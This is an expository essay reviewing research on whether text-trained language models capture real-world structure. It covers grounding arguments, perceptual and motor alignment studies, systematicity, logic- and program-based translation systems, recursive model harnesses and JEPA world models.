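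Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model images or a body is not enough to make its internal states refer to things in the world. Developers trained CLIP, an image model, to match pictures with captions, and that training does not clearly favour states that track the world beyond what the matching requires. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model splits an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but its training does not depend on whether the robot succeeds. Newer robot models learn from images, language and action together. In their 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière count these among the most interesting cases, because training favours states that help the system bring about a particular result.

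One of their thought experiments shows how far the three accounts disagree. Two models have exactly the same parameters, but developers trained one in the normal way, while the other got its parameters from a random number generator by coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained copy's states are about nothing, because no process selected them. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the copy's states mean whatever the original's mean, because they stand in the same relations. On Mandelkern and Linzen's approach, the copy's words would also seem not to refer to anything, since they came from no community. But the words of a crude program that strings English together by counting which word tends to follow which may refer, because they have the usual history, even though the program has no states that track dogs or uranium.

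The trained model and its copy would give identical advice about tires or anything else, so the dispute about reference does not affect whether that advice is good. The quality of the advice depends more on whether a model's internal relations match those in the world, which researchers can test.

### Colours, directions and pictures

Abdou and colleagues tested this for colour in 2021. They compared text-only models' representations of colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. If a model has learned the structure, its representations of "red" and "orange" should be closer together than those of "red" and "blue". They found a significant correspondence, which was closer on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

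Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary prose. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a few examples that paired a word such as "left" with a grid drawn in text characters, then tested related words such as "right". They ran a similar test on colour words and the numerical codes computers use for them. The smaller models struggled, but the largest handled several words for which it had received no example. Because a model could have memorized the usual answers from web pages about maps and colour codes, they also rotated the worlds, so that every word had a new position but the relations between the words stayed the same. The largest model did better with rotated worlds than with worlds where the words were assigned at random.

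Rotation also shows that relations between words are not enough to connect them to the world. Suppose a learner has worked out from text only that north is opposite south and east is opposite west. It can place the four words on a map in eight ways that fit those facts, namely four rotations and the mirror image of each. An example with north at the top leaves two possibilities, since east may be on the right or the left, and an example of east or west settles it. The learner needs two examples instead of four, and the saving would be much larger in a domain with hundreds of words, such as colour. But it still needs some examples, however often text repeats those relations. Other sentences, such as "the sun rises in the east", help only if the learner can already connect some of their words to the map.

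These experiments used models that are now far behind the best ones. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, used newer text-only models, from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compared them with a network that had learned only from images and another that had learned only from natural sounds. For the comparison with vision, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the captions to the language model and gave the pictures to the image network. They then measured how similarly the two arranged the same items:

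$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|C_1 \cap P_1| + |C_2 \cap P_2| + \dots + |C_n \cap P_n|}{n \times k}$$

Here *n* is the number of items. *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of *k* items whose captions are nearest to caption *i* in the language model, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the set of *k* items whose pictures are nearest to picture *i* in the image network. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two sets share, averaged over all items. If *k* = 10 and the two sets share three items, the fraction for item *i* is 0.3. With this many pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average.

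The experimenters asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, asked it to imagine hearing it, or gave neither instruction. They then let it write 128 tokens and averaged its internal states over them. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the instruction to see brought the states closer to those of the image network and further from those of the sound network, and the instruction to hear had the opposite effect.

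One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", fried rice with an omelette. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard species in Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, the model described the rice, the omelette and the sauce, and the nearest neighbours then included filled pancakes and spaghetti with pulled pork.

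Wang and colleagues checked that visual vocabulary alone did not explain the effect. Alignment fell both when they replaced the sensory words with neutral ones and when they added ten random visual words to each caption, so the details had to fit the scene. But in longer texts of 256 tokens, even the wrong instruction did better than none. They suggest this is because many sounds, such as barking, come from things with a characteristic appearance.

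The instruction led the model to write out information it already had about the dish, without adding any. When Wang and colleagues measured the states for the caption alone, before the model wrote anything, the instructions lowered alignment. This is good evidence that text carries a fair amount of visual structure, and that a model may not use it without a prompt.

Asking a model to imagine seeing a scene had a small practical benefit. The model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures using only captions written by another model. The instruction raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers, but brought no improvement on questions about calculation or translation.

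### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a much poorer match. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and compared the results with ratings that earlier researchers had collected, using the same instructions, from 829 people for some scales and 3,500 for the others. Seven scales, such as how pleasant a word is and how easy it is to imagine what it names, do not ask about a particular sense or movement. Six ask how much people experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five ask how much it involves moving the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

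The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at above 0.5 on most of the seven general scales, and significantly less on the scales for senses and movement. Because people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues compared the models' agreement with individual people to people's agreement among themselves, testing one model on one scale at a time. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

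They also compared how the ratings arrange words when several scales are combined. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles because of its taste and appearance. The two ChatGPT models' arrangements matched people's only slightly less well for the senses than for the general scales (by 0.13 standard deviations), but far less well for movement (by 1.87). Google's models did more than two standard deviations worse for both the senses and movement than for the general scales.

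Xu and colleagues then tested whether learning from images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. If images made the difference, GPT-4 and Gemini should show the largest gains in similarity to human ratings on the scales most related to sight. The researchers used the human ratings to calculate how strongly each scale correlates with the scale for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and about zero for taste. These correlations accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

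This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than having trained on images, and Xu and colleagues say that limited access to training details made the effect of images hard to isolate. In their comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5's largest shortfall was on taste, where its agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another. GPT-4's shortfall on taste was 0.05. Photographs contain no tastes, so something other than images, perhaps a larger model or better text, probably accounts for much of that improvement and could have helped with sight too. Gemini had also trained on images, but its shortfall on sight was 1.79 standard deviations, only slightly smaller than PaLM's 2.10.

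The result for movement is more robust because it holds in some form for all four models, though they are now several generations old. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that people seldom describe movements in writing. Few texts mention what someone's torso does as they sit down, presumably because readers already know. This resembles the pendulum in the other room, except that a few facts about movement do get into the text. Wang and colleagues reply that weak ratings don't rule out better representations, since instructing the models to see and hear brought out structure that the models' states for the caption alone did not show. They tested sight and sound but not movement, where the gap is largest.

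### Relations without perceptual content

Xie and Alanwar propose a way to sort these findings. They compare language to a code for which the speaker and the listener hold the same lookup table. The word "car" is an index into the table, and the listener's own senses supplied the entry for it. To illustrate how much such a code leaves out, they use a game in which one person describes a picture and another, who cannot see it, draws it. The drawing never matches the picture, but a third person can usually guess what the picture shows.

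Xie and Alanwar argue that text contains the indices and the relations between them, so a model can recover which entries are similar, where they sit in relation to each other and how they combine. Text lacks the perceptual content of the entries, which a model without sensors has to infer from neighbouring entries. Xie and Alanwar compare such a model to people born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour.

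On this account, a text-only model should be able to say that teal lies between blue and green and that a lime is greener than a lemon, and to describe in broad terms what a "striped zebra-coloured sofa" would look like. But it should not be able to judge which of two unlabelled paint chips better matches the sofa in someone's living room. It should also lose fine distinctions before coarse ones. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding consistent with this, that language models' representations reproduced the boundaries of human categories but discarded finer differences that people keep.

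Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. This is compatible with blind people often not knowing the colours of particular animals, if people often talk about how colours relate to each other but often don't mention what colour an animal is. In that case, what blind people learn depends on what others mention, not on whether the subject is perceptual.

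The paint chips raise the same difficulty. If someone measured them, typed in the colour codes and asked the model again, it would have a good chance of being right. Measurement turns perceptual content into relations between numbers, and people have written down an enormous number of measurements. A text-only model lacks only what nobody has yet described or measured in enough detail. That still includes most of what is in front of a person at any moment, but not much of physics or chemistry.

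### What is still in dispute

Most of these writers would now accept that models trained on text share some of the structure of human concepts, but they disagree about whether perceptual content is just more structure. Piantadosi and Hill treat the look of a coconut as a further part of its conceptual role, so that each added sense enriches a concept the model already has. Xie and Alanwar hold that perceptual content is a different kind of thing, which only a receiver with senses can have. The movement ratings offer a way to test part of this. If a model trained on far more written description of movement came to agree with people's ratings, the earlier gap would have been due to what the training text left out. If the gap persisted however much description developers added, it would look more like a limit of text itself.

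Shared structure may also be less human than it seems. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models' internal states could be about features of the world that matter for prediction but don't match human concepts. Two systems can have the same nearest neighbours for most words for different reasons, and comparing them on an ordinary list of words would hardly show the difference.

A model that has this structure may still not use it. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a state as a representation only if the system uses the information it carries. A model's states for "car", "tires" and "shop" may be related to one another in the right way, yet the model may still recommend walking to the tire shop. Researchers could not tell whether the model uses these relations by measuring how its states are arranged. They would have to change the states and check whether the answer changes with them.

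## The view that structure must be built into the system

A model can have the right relations among its internal states and still answer without using them. One response is to design the system so that its answers must depend on those relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known argument for doing so in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They objected to theories that explained thought in terms of networks of simple connected units, from which today's language models developed. They held that people think in a "language of thought", whose representations combine by rules, as words do in a sentence.

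### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have certain rearrangements of it. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, explains the argument with a mind that can have only four thoughts, the thoughts that John or Mary loves John or Mary. Suppose the mind builds them from a symbol for John, a symbol for Mary, a symbol for loving and one way of combining them. Then whatever lets it think "John loves Mary" also lets it think "Mary loves John", and if it loses the symbol for loving, it loses both thoughts.

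If the mind had one unbroken symbol for each thought, say ♥ for "John loves Mary" and ♣ for "Mary loves John", losing ♥ would not affect ♣, and there could easily be people who can think one thought but not the other. Since there seem to be no such people, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts. They admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic language is, but argued that even a little systematicity is a problem for a theory compatible with there being none. They thought network theories had this problem, because a designer can wire a network to represent both thoughts or only one.

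Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, agreed that networks as such do not explain the pattern, but found that the argument sets a standard so high that systems with parts and rules fail it too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell the example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. It can write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. A rule that the lover must come before the beloved in the list John, Mary, Jane would produce this result. The machine cannot represent Mary loving John, even though it builds its sentences from parts and their meanings depend on the parts and their order.

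Allowing sentences inside sentences doesn't help. With such a grammar, a machine that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that, but not necessarily the sentence with John and Mary swapped. Aizawa compares both theories to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and needed an extra assumption to keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's system needs no such assumption, because the two planets' orbits lie inside the Earth's.

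Eponon and colleagues conclude that common improvements to language models, such as prompts that ask for written-out reasoning and training on human feedback, are extra assumptions like Ptolemy's, and that larger models will still need them. But the comparison is about what a theory explains. A developer only has to show that the grammar in use lets any name fill either place, which anyone can check by reading it, and not that every possible grammar is systematic. Researchers can't read a trained network's rules, so they have to test it on new combinations, for example with SCAN, a set of simple commands that networks have often failed to recombine.

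Aizawa's example still matters to developers because it shows that parts and rules guarantee nothing until someone specifies which combinations they allow. Another question is how to translate an ordinary English sentence into those parts and rules.

### Sentences into logic

*Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2021) presents a system that contains no neural network. Its Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model describes how text could arise from a theory, which is a list of statements that hold in some world. The model generates proofs from the theory, each ending in a statement written in logic, and turns each of these statements into an English sentence. To read text, a program works backwards from the sentences to the logical statements, and then to a theory that would explain them.

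"Alex wrote a book" becomes

$$\exists a\,\big(\text{name}(a)=\text{"Alex"} \wedge \exists b\,(\text{book}(b) \wedge \exists w\,(\text{write}(w) \wedge \text{arg1}(w)=a \wedge \text{arg2}(w)=b))\big)$$

In words, there is something named Alex, a book, and an act of writing whose first argument is Alex and whose second is the book. "John loves Mary" likewise becomes an act of loving whose first argument is John and whose second is Mary, and "Mary loves John" swaps them. The notation allows any individual in either place, so it cannot have a gap like the one in Aizawa's machine.

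The program then looks for theories from which all the statements follow. It scores a set of statements *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* by adding up over possible theories *T* and proofs π:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{T,\,\pi} p(T) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\pi_i \mid T)$$

where each π<sub>i</sub> is a proof of *x<sub>i</sub>*. Smaller theories have a higher *p*(*T*), so one general rule usually beats a long list of separate facts. Since there are far too many theories to add up, the program begins with one that works and repeatedly proposes a small change. It might replace the bare fact that a shape is a square with the rule that whatever is both a rectangle and a rhombus is a square. It accepts or rejects each change by a procedure that favours more probable theories. To answer a question, it scores the statement and its negation, and returns "unknown" if the scores are too close.

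Saparov and Mitchell's program, which had learned from 55 labelled sentences and a short list of words, answered all 5,270 questions correctly on part of ProofWriter, a set of artificial reasoning problems. The better of two neural systems got 98.82%, although it had trained on other parts of the same collection.

The program's perfect score depended on people choosing intuitionistic logic for it. With classical logic it scored 93.43%, although its proofs were valid both times. In one problem, a switch is on, the circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on, and the circuit is also complete if it does not have the switch. In classical logic the circuit either has the switch or doesn't, so it is complete. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so the answer is "unknown", which the test counts as correct.

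Ordinary sentences were much harder for Saparov and Mitchell's program. They wrote 600 questions about invented places, with most of the supporting sentences taken from Simple English Wikipedia. The program answered 43.1% correctly, against 33.8% for UnifiedQA, a neural system of the time. Where the text defined a term, for example by stating that every river longer than 500 km is major, the program got 33.3% right and UnifiedQA 7.3%. The program got none of the counting questions right, while UnifiedQA got 20%.

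Much of the difficulty lay in turning sentences into logic. Saparov and Mitchell had written the grammar rules by hand, and their parser covered only 79.8% of the new material. It had no rules for some kinds of subordinate clause, for example, or for spelling mistakes. The program also treated each sentence as independent, so it could not link a pronoun to an earlier sentence. Boxer, an older parser, covered everything but often got the meaning wrong, and with a theorem prover attached it answered only 9.7% of the questions. The proofs guarantee that a conclusion follows from the logical statements, but not that those statements match the English.

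### Sentences into programs

A language model has seen far more English than anyone could cover with handwritten rules, so it is an obvious candidate for the translator. Collins, Wong and colleagues made an early attempt in *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022). They asked people and GPT-3 for plans, such as how to get a sofa onto a roof. When they banned the words that people had used most in their first answers, GPT-3's plans worsened more than people's did. They then had a language model translate planning problems into programs for a separate solver. This combination coped better with unfamiliar problems, though only in a simplified artificial setting.

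Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, generalized this into a proposal they call rational meaning construction. A person writes a small program that simulates some part of the world, including what is uncertain about it. The language model turns each statement into a condition that rules out simulated worlds where the statement is false, and each question into a query about the remaining worlds.

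A simplified version of their main example, a tug-of-war tournament, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the only sentences are "Josh won against Lio" and "Would Gabe beat Josh?"

```
strength(player):  strong or weak, each with probability 1/2
beats(a, b):       the stronger player wins; if equal, toss a coin

condition  beats(Josh, Lio)
query      beats(Gabe, Josh)
```

A strong player beats an opponent of unknown strength with probability 3/4, because the opponent is equally likely to be weak, which means a certain win, or strong, which means a coin toss. By the same reasoning a weak player wins with probability 1/4. After Josh's win,

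$$P(\text{Josh strong} \mid \text{Josh beat Lio}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14} = \tfrac34$$

Gabe, about whom nothing is known, beats a strong Josh with probability 1/4 and a weak one with probability 3/4, so

$$P(\text{Gabe beats Josh} \mid \text{Josh beat Lio}) = \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$$

Gabe's chance was 1/2 before the news about Josh. If Josh also beats Alex, the probability that Josh is strong rises to 0.9 and Gabe's chance falls to 0.3, without anyone having to write a rule for how much a second win should count.

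But if the text says "Lio lost to Josh" and the translator writes `beats(Lio, Josh)`, the same calculation now gives Gabe a chance of 5/8. The arithmetic is still exact, and nothing in the answer shows that the translator swapped the winner and loser.

In Wong and colleagues' version, each player has a strength drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness that sets how often the player slacks off. The computer simulates tournaments and discards those that contradict a condition, until 1,000 remain. Given that Josh had beaten Lio, Alex and then both together, the computer estimated Gabe's chance of beating Josh at 23.90%. When Gabe did win, its estimate of Gabe's strength depended on the text's description of Josh. If Josh was often lazy, Gabe may just have been lucky, but if Josh rarely was, Gabe is probably strong.

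The translator, a model called Codex trained on code, handled varied wording well. It mapped all the new sentences about Josh's early wins to the function for winning a match, though none contained "won" or "against". It had to invent numbers for vague words, translating "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. The translation lost the suggestion in "even working as a team" that Lio and Alex cooperated well, because the program has no variable for teamwork.

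A handwritten grammar fails visibly when it has no rule for a sentence, but a language model nearly always produces some translation, so its errors are harder to notice. Wong and colleagues offer their dialogues as illustrations and did not measure how often the translations are right. They wrote the simulation themselves for most examples. This limits the method more than the translation does, because a fact can affect the answer only if the program can represent it.

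### A new program for each situation

In 2025 several of the same researchers removed the handwritten simulation. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, start from the observation that nobody can reason with everything they know at once. A person asked about a canoe race brings in some relevant knowledge and leaves out the rest. Their system does this in stages, using an openly available language model, Llama-3.1-70B, for all the writing:

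1. The model translates the statements and questions into code that may mention functions nobody has defined yet, such as one for taking an energy drink.
2. It writes out relevant background in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which.
3. It writes a full program that defines every function.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and computes the probabilities.

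In the first two stages the model produces several candidates, and a second prompt has it score them and keep the best. The finished program only has to run and return a result.

To test the system, the researchers wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with questions about the athletes' strength, their effort in particular matches and who would win next. About 80 people answered the questions in each of two experiments, one with detailed background and one with little. In a third experiment, 20 people made up remarks that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete had pulled a muscle, and 20 others judged the resulting stories. The researchers compared the system with Llama-3.1-70B, which answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

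The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one group of people's answers matched another's. They matched better than the language model's own answers, and the difference was largest for the invented remarks. In biathlon, which participants said they did not know well, the system and the language model alone did about equally well. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model alone tended to change its answers too much after surprising evidence, so that a fast runner's single loss to a slow one could be enough to reverse its answer about who was faster.

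These comparisons use human judgment rather than a known right answer, and Llama-3.1-70B is far behind current models. Wong and colleagues expect stronger models to answer better by themselves and also to write better programs, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

They call such programs "coherent by design". All the answers come from a single set of simulated worlds, so if Gabe has a 30% chance of beating Josh in a match, Josh has a 70% chance of beating Gabe. A language model that answers the two questions separately may give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. But coherent answers can still all be wrong. In the code it wrote, the language model multiplied an athlete's pull by 1.3 for the energy drink and by 0.7 for a pulled shoulder. The calculation uses these numbers as if they were known, but they are only the model's guesses.

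Some programs did not match the English they came from. For example, when the background said that a team's average speed decides the race, the program sometimes left out the averaging. The language model also struggled with the idea that an injury affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events. It could rearrange the building blocks in its examples, but it had trouble inventing new ones. The language model therefore limits compositional generalization in a system meant to provide it.

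The question about new tires shows how this would affect everyday advice. If the language model wrote a program with variables for distance, walking time and effort, but none for where the car is, the calculation would favour walking. It would be coherent, and the program would pass the check that it runs.

### Text that spells out its relations

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who in 1984 proposed a mathematical definition of what machines can learn, suggests keeping a neural network that predicts tokens but adding tokens to the text it reads. The added tokens gather everything said about an object next to its name. Valiant (2026) calls this the Unary Relational Integracode in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*.

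Take a story in which Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. Before training, existing software would analyze the grammar and work out which words refer to the same person. It would then split each relation into two one-place labels, one for the subject and one for the object, and attach them to the names:

| Name in the text | Labels added after it |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹, Revenges² |
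| Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
| Sue | Likes¹, Revenges¹ |

Insulted¹ marks the person who did the insulting, and Insulted² marks the person who was insulted. In ordinary text, the facts about Joe may be pages apart, and the network has to learn to connect them. The labels put these facts side by side, even if one sentence called him "he". The network learns to predict the labels as well as the words. If a new story mentions only the insult and the friendship, it should predict Revenges¹ at Sue and Revenges² at Bob.

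The recoding is meant to make it possible to learn rules such as

$$\forall x\, \forall z\, \big[\{\exists y\ \text{Insulted}(x,y)\ \&\ \text{Likes}(z,y)\}\ \text{OR}\ \{\dots\}\ \approx\ \text{Revenges}(z,x)\big]$$

which means that *z* takes revenge on *x* roughly when *x* insulted someone whom *z* likes, or when one of the other listed conditions holds. The rule comes from Robust Logic, a system that Valiant published in 2000 for reasoning with learned and therefore uncertain rules. A question such as whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine requires a chain of rules, since presumably nobody trained on examples of Greek philosophers and their kitchen appliances. Robust Logic gives a guarantee for such chains. If two rules are each right 90% of the time, a conclusion that needs both is right at least 80% of the time, provided that the situations resemble those the system learned from.

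The 80% comes from subtracting the two 10% error rates from 100%. Ten such rules in a row guarantee nothing, because their error rates add up to 100%. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy over ten steps would require rules that are right 99% of the time. The guarantee is valid, but useful only for short chains or very accurate rules.

Valiant proves that the recoded rule gives the right predictions in every scene where no relation occurs more than once. Predicting Sue's revenge takes four conditions: Insulted¹ at one name, Insulted² at a second, Likes¹ at a third and Likes² at the second again. The whole rule becomes a list of alternatives, each with at most four conditions. For any fixed maximum number of conditions, algorithms can learn such lists in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

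That restriction excludes much ordinary text. Suppose Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Joan likes Bill. Sue and Joan are both labelled Likes¹, Joe and Bill are both labelled Likes², and no label records who likes whom. Because Joan is labelled Likes¹ and Joe is labelled Likes², the formula wrongly predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob. The recoding also gives the same labels to a story in which John and Mary love each other and one in which each loves only themselves, since both names are labelled Loves¹ and Loves² in both stories. Saparov and Mitchell's notation avoids this by giving every act of loving its own symbol.

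Valiant describes the problem and suggests that a system could detect passages with repeated relations and decline to predict relations there. He also thinks the problem need not arise, because the network will learn some function that has passed tests on real text, rather than this exact formula, and it can still use the original words. This second answer is plausible, but it replaces the proof with testing, which is how developers already judge ordinary language models.

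Valiant shows that a good formula exists and that some algorithm can learn it efficiently, but not that the network's usual training would find it. The number of possible combinations is also large, up to 1,000⁴, or a trillion, with four conditions and a window of 1,000 words. If related words always lie within 20 words of one another, the number is closer to 20⁴, or 160,000, and Valiant hopes that real text is like this.

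Nobody has yet tested the recoding in a language model. A small 2008 experiment by Valiant and the computer scientist Loizos Michael found that Robust Logic with some grammatical information improved the prediction of missing words, but it did not use this code. Valiant lists open questions, including which relations to label, how accurate the analysis has to be and whether a network can apply several rules in one pass. The proposal also depends on software analyzing each sentence correctly before the network processes it. If the software links "he" to Bob instead of Joe, the network learns from an incorrect version of the story.

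Valiant seems to overstate one argument for his design, that current models lose any relations they have worked out each time they predict a new token, whereas his would write them down. A standard model outputs only words, but it can still use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Explicit labels would still have the advantage that people could read and check them.

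### Code that divides the task

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab put the structure in the harness, the software that decides what the network reads, and leave the text and the network's design unchanged. Most harnesses add every step of the work to one transcript, which the model rereads each time it acts. The paper's main subject is the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming session. The model writes code that inspects pieces of the input, sends some of them to fresh copies of a language model and combines the results.

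Suppose someone wants to know how many of 50,000 customer messages are complaints. The main model might write a loop that takes 50 messages at a time, asks a fresh copy of itself to label them and counts the complaints. With twice as many messages, the loop would run twice as many times, but no single call would get longer. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", because every call receives a familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new.

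To test this, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model learned to retrieve particular items from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of text and was tested on 2 million to 4 million. They also trained the network without a harness on the same short tasks.

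The bare network often earned higher rewards on the short tasks, but less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. The Recursive Language Model learned more slowly, and its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. When a text did not fit into the bare network's context window, the researchers extended the window with a standard technique, so the network was working well outside its normal range on the longest texts. The harness is meant to avoid that situation, but the extension makes the bare network's trouble with long tasks less surprising.

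Other harnesses helped show which part of the structure mattered. One that could write code but could not call fresh copies did well on tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links in a graph. It fell behind on tasks where the pieces needed judgment, such as classifying questions by topic. Another could call copies, but not from inside its code. On short texts it learned strategies that do not work on long ones, such as reading a fixed portion of the data. The Recursive Language Model also did best when Zhang and colleagues changed the subject instead of the length, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematical problems.

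They then turned to eight harder benchmarks, most with very long inputs, and added a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives average scores.

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare network | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive Language Model, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| The same, after training on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM-27B | n/a | 58.5 |

RLM-27B is Qwen3.8-27B after training on artificial tasks made for this purpose. It scored 12.4 points higher than the original model in the same harness, which is the 26.9% average improvement that Zhang and colleagues report. Both systems use the harness, so that figure measures the effect of training. The harness itself raised the score from 30.5 to 46.1. It lowered the weaker model's score, and even after training on the short tasks that model did no better than the bare network, so the benefit of dividing a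 task depends on how well the model can divide it.

The artificial tasks were also tailored to the benchmarks. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate set of its problems and had it work out a program that would solve them. It then made new problems, with different content, that the same program would also solve. Training on the six short tasks, which did not resemble the eight benchmarks in this way, added only 2.4 points for the stronger model, and this is probably the better guide to gains on tasks that nobody has prepared for. The gains also varied between benchmarks. RLM-27B rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on one benchmark of very long documents but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on a test of web research, although it needed fewer steps and tokens there.

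The code loops over all the messages, so it leaves none out, and its total is correct if the labels are. But the labels come from the neural network. Zhang and colleagues could check the labels for one of the tasks, and found that the copies labelled pieces about as accurately in long tasks as in short ones. Steady accuracy is enough for estimating a proportion, but not for every kind of question. If a copy wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a search for a single threat produces about one false alarm in 1,000 messages and about 64 in 64,000.

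In their last experiment, each sequence had four tasks, and the answer to one unlocked the next. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the individual tasks, but it completed only 55.2% of the sequences when it worked in a single transcript. After further training, it learned to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. If the tasks were independent, a 97.5% success rate on each would give about 90% for all four, so the fresh copies removed much, but not all, of the loss. Telling the model to work this way without training it to do so lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

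The division can also go wrong before any copy starts work. If the first page of a document defines a major river as any river longer than 500 km, a copy that receives only page 40 will apply its own standard instead. Its input looks familiar, and its answer may be sensible for that page. The main model has to identify the definition as relevant and pass it along, but nothing in the harness makes it do so.

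## The view that models must learn by predicting and acting in worlds

A program about a trip to the tire shop can take the car into account only if its writer included a variable for it. Some researchers want the learner to discover what matters instead, by predicting what happens next in a world and, where possible, acting in it. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as arguing that language models are "limited to the discrete world of text" and "can't predict the consequences of their actions".

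LeCun also objects to what such models predict. A model completing "the glass fell and" may have the event right but still have to split its probability among "broke", "shattered" and "smashed". Training rewards better guesses about the writer's word choice as well as about the glass. The problem is worse for video, where a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree moves in the wind. LeCun wants models to predict the state of the world and leave out unpredictable details.

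### Joint-embedding prediction

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a recent version that works like this:

1. An encoder *E* turns the current observation *o<sub>k</sub>* into an embedding.
2. A predictor *P* takes this embedding and an encoded action *g*(*a<sub>k</sub>*), and predicts the embedding of the next observation.
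3. The encoder then embeds the observation that the robot actually reached, and training shrinks the distance between the two embeddings.
4. To plan, the predictor runs several steps ahead on its own predictions, and a planner looks for actions that end near the embedding of the goal.

The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) - E(o_{k+1}) \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(E)$$

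Without the last term, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by turning all observations into the same numbers, but the embedding would then contain no information. The term 𝓡 penalizes this collapse by pushing the embeddings towards a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

Since no part of the model reconstructs the image, *Flow Policies* concludes that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. But what affects the next state can still be irrelevant to the task. For example, the loss doesn't discourage the encoder from storing information about a clock on the wall, which is perfectly predictable but useless for picking up a cup.

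### Where the programme stands

The most impressive practical result so far comes from V-JEPA 2. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. It could then control a robot arm that was not used to collect any of that data. It needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a planner that generates video needs about four minutes.

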